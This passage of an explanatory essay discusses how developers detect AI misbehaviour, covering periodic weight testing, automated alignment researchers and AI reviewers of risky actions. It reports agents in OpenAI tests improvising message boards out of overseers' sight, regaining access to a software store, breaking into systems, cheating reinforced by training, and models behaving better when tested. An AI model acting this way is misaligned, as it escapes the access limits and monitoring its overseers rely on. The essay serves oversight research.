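What a model learns in context disappears with the session unless it is saved. Many systems now save notes between sessions, and the agents in the OpenAI tests made their own storage. Those that started on 10 and 11 July could read what others had written since 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to the software store.

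Training also built the behaviour into the weights. OpenAI says that the agents that set up the July message board had been trained while the first board existed. During training, some agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases, and the rewards reinforced this. So training could turn something one agent discovered in its context into a tendency that later copies had from the start.

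Agents that share messages may need testing as a group, because a good result for one agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective than those of individual agents, but less aligned with the developers' intentions.

### Testing the weights at intervals

Since the weights change only in training, a developer can save copies of a model as training proceeds and test each of them. The delay then depends on how often the developer tests and how good the test is. If the tests are D days apart, and each has a probability p of detecting a change, then

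average delay = D × (1/p - 1/2).

On average, the first test comes half an interval after the change, and 1/p - 1 tests fail before one succeeds, where p is the probability that a test succeeds. With a weekly test that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the average delay is 4.3 days. If the test succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the average delay is 66.5 days. Running it daily would reduce this to 9.5 days.

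The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of success. But a test that isn't designed to detect a behaviour will miss it every time, however often the developer runs it. For example, OpenAI had records of the cheating that increased during training, but didn't find the trend until the break-in gave it a reason to look. Tests could also fail repeatedly if a model recognises them and behaves better during them.

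The same weights can also behave very differently in another setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a commercial product's instructions and software. This is reassuring about the product, but tests of the product alone could have missed the tendency almost completely.

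Finding the cause takes even longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Models as evaluators

If people are too slow, models might do the work. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents invented and tested training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

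Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap in safety scores on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

This is impressive evidence about repairing failures, but evaluators also have to discover them. Public benchmarks already measured all ten behaviours before the agents began, whereas nobody had a benchmark for improvised message boards in May 2026. The paper's title reflects this limit with the words "well-characterized", which are missing from the title of the version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

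In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a related case, in which the evaluator is weaker than the model. They gave agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and the agents did better than human researchers. This was a single problem with a clear measure of success, the kind that automated search handles best.

Models can also check for dangerous actions directly. OpenAI tested a model that reviews risky actions by running it on some of the agents' records from July, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Such a reviewer can read far more than a person can, but it may fail on the same things as the model it is checking. When two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, both will miss only 1 per cent if their misses are unrelated. That figure rises to 10 per cent if they always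 miss the same ones. Two models trained on similar data by the same company are probably somewhere in between, and the company can't tell where unless it has examples that both of them missed.

A reviewer's similarity to the model can sometimes help. Hu, Koyejo and Potts, for example, needed the student's own base model to uncover a hidden preference in the student's training data. A developer therefore has reasons to use both a closely related model and a reviewer with a very different background.

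Neither would have changed much on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff received an accurate alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
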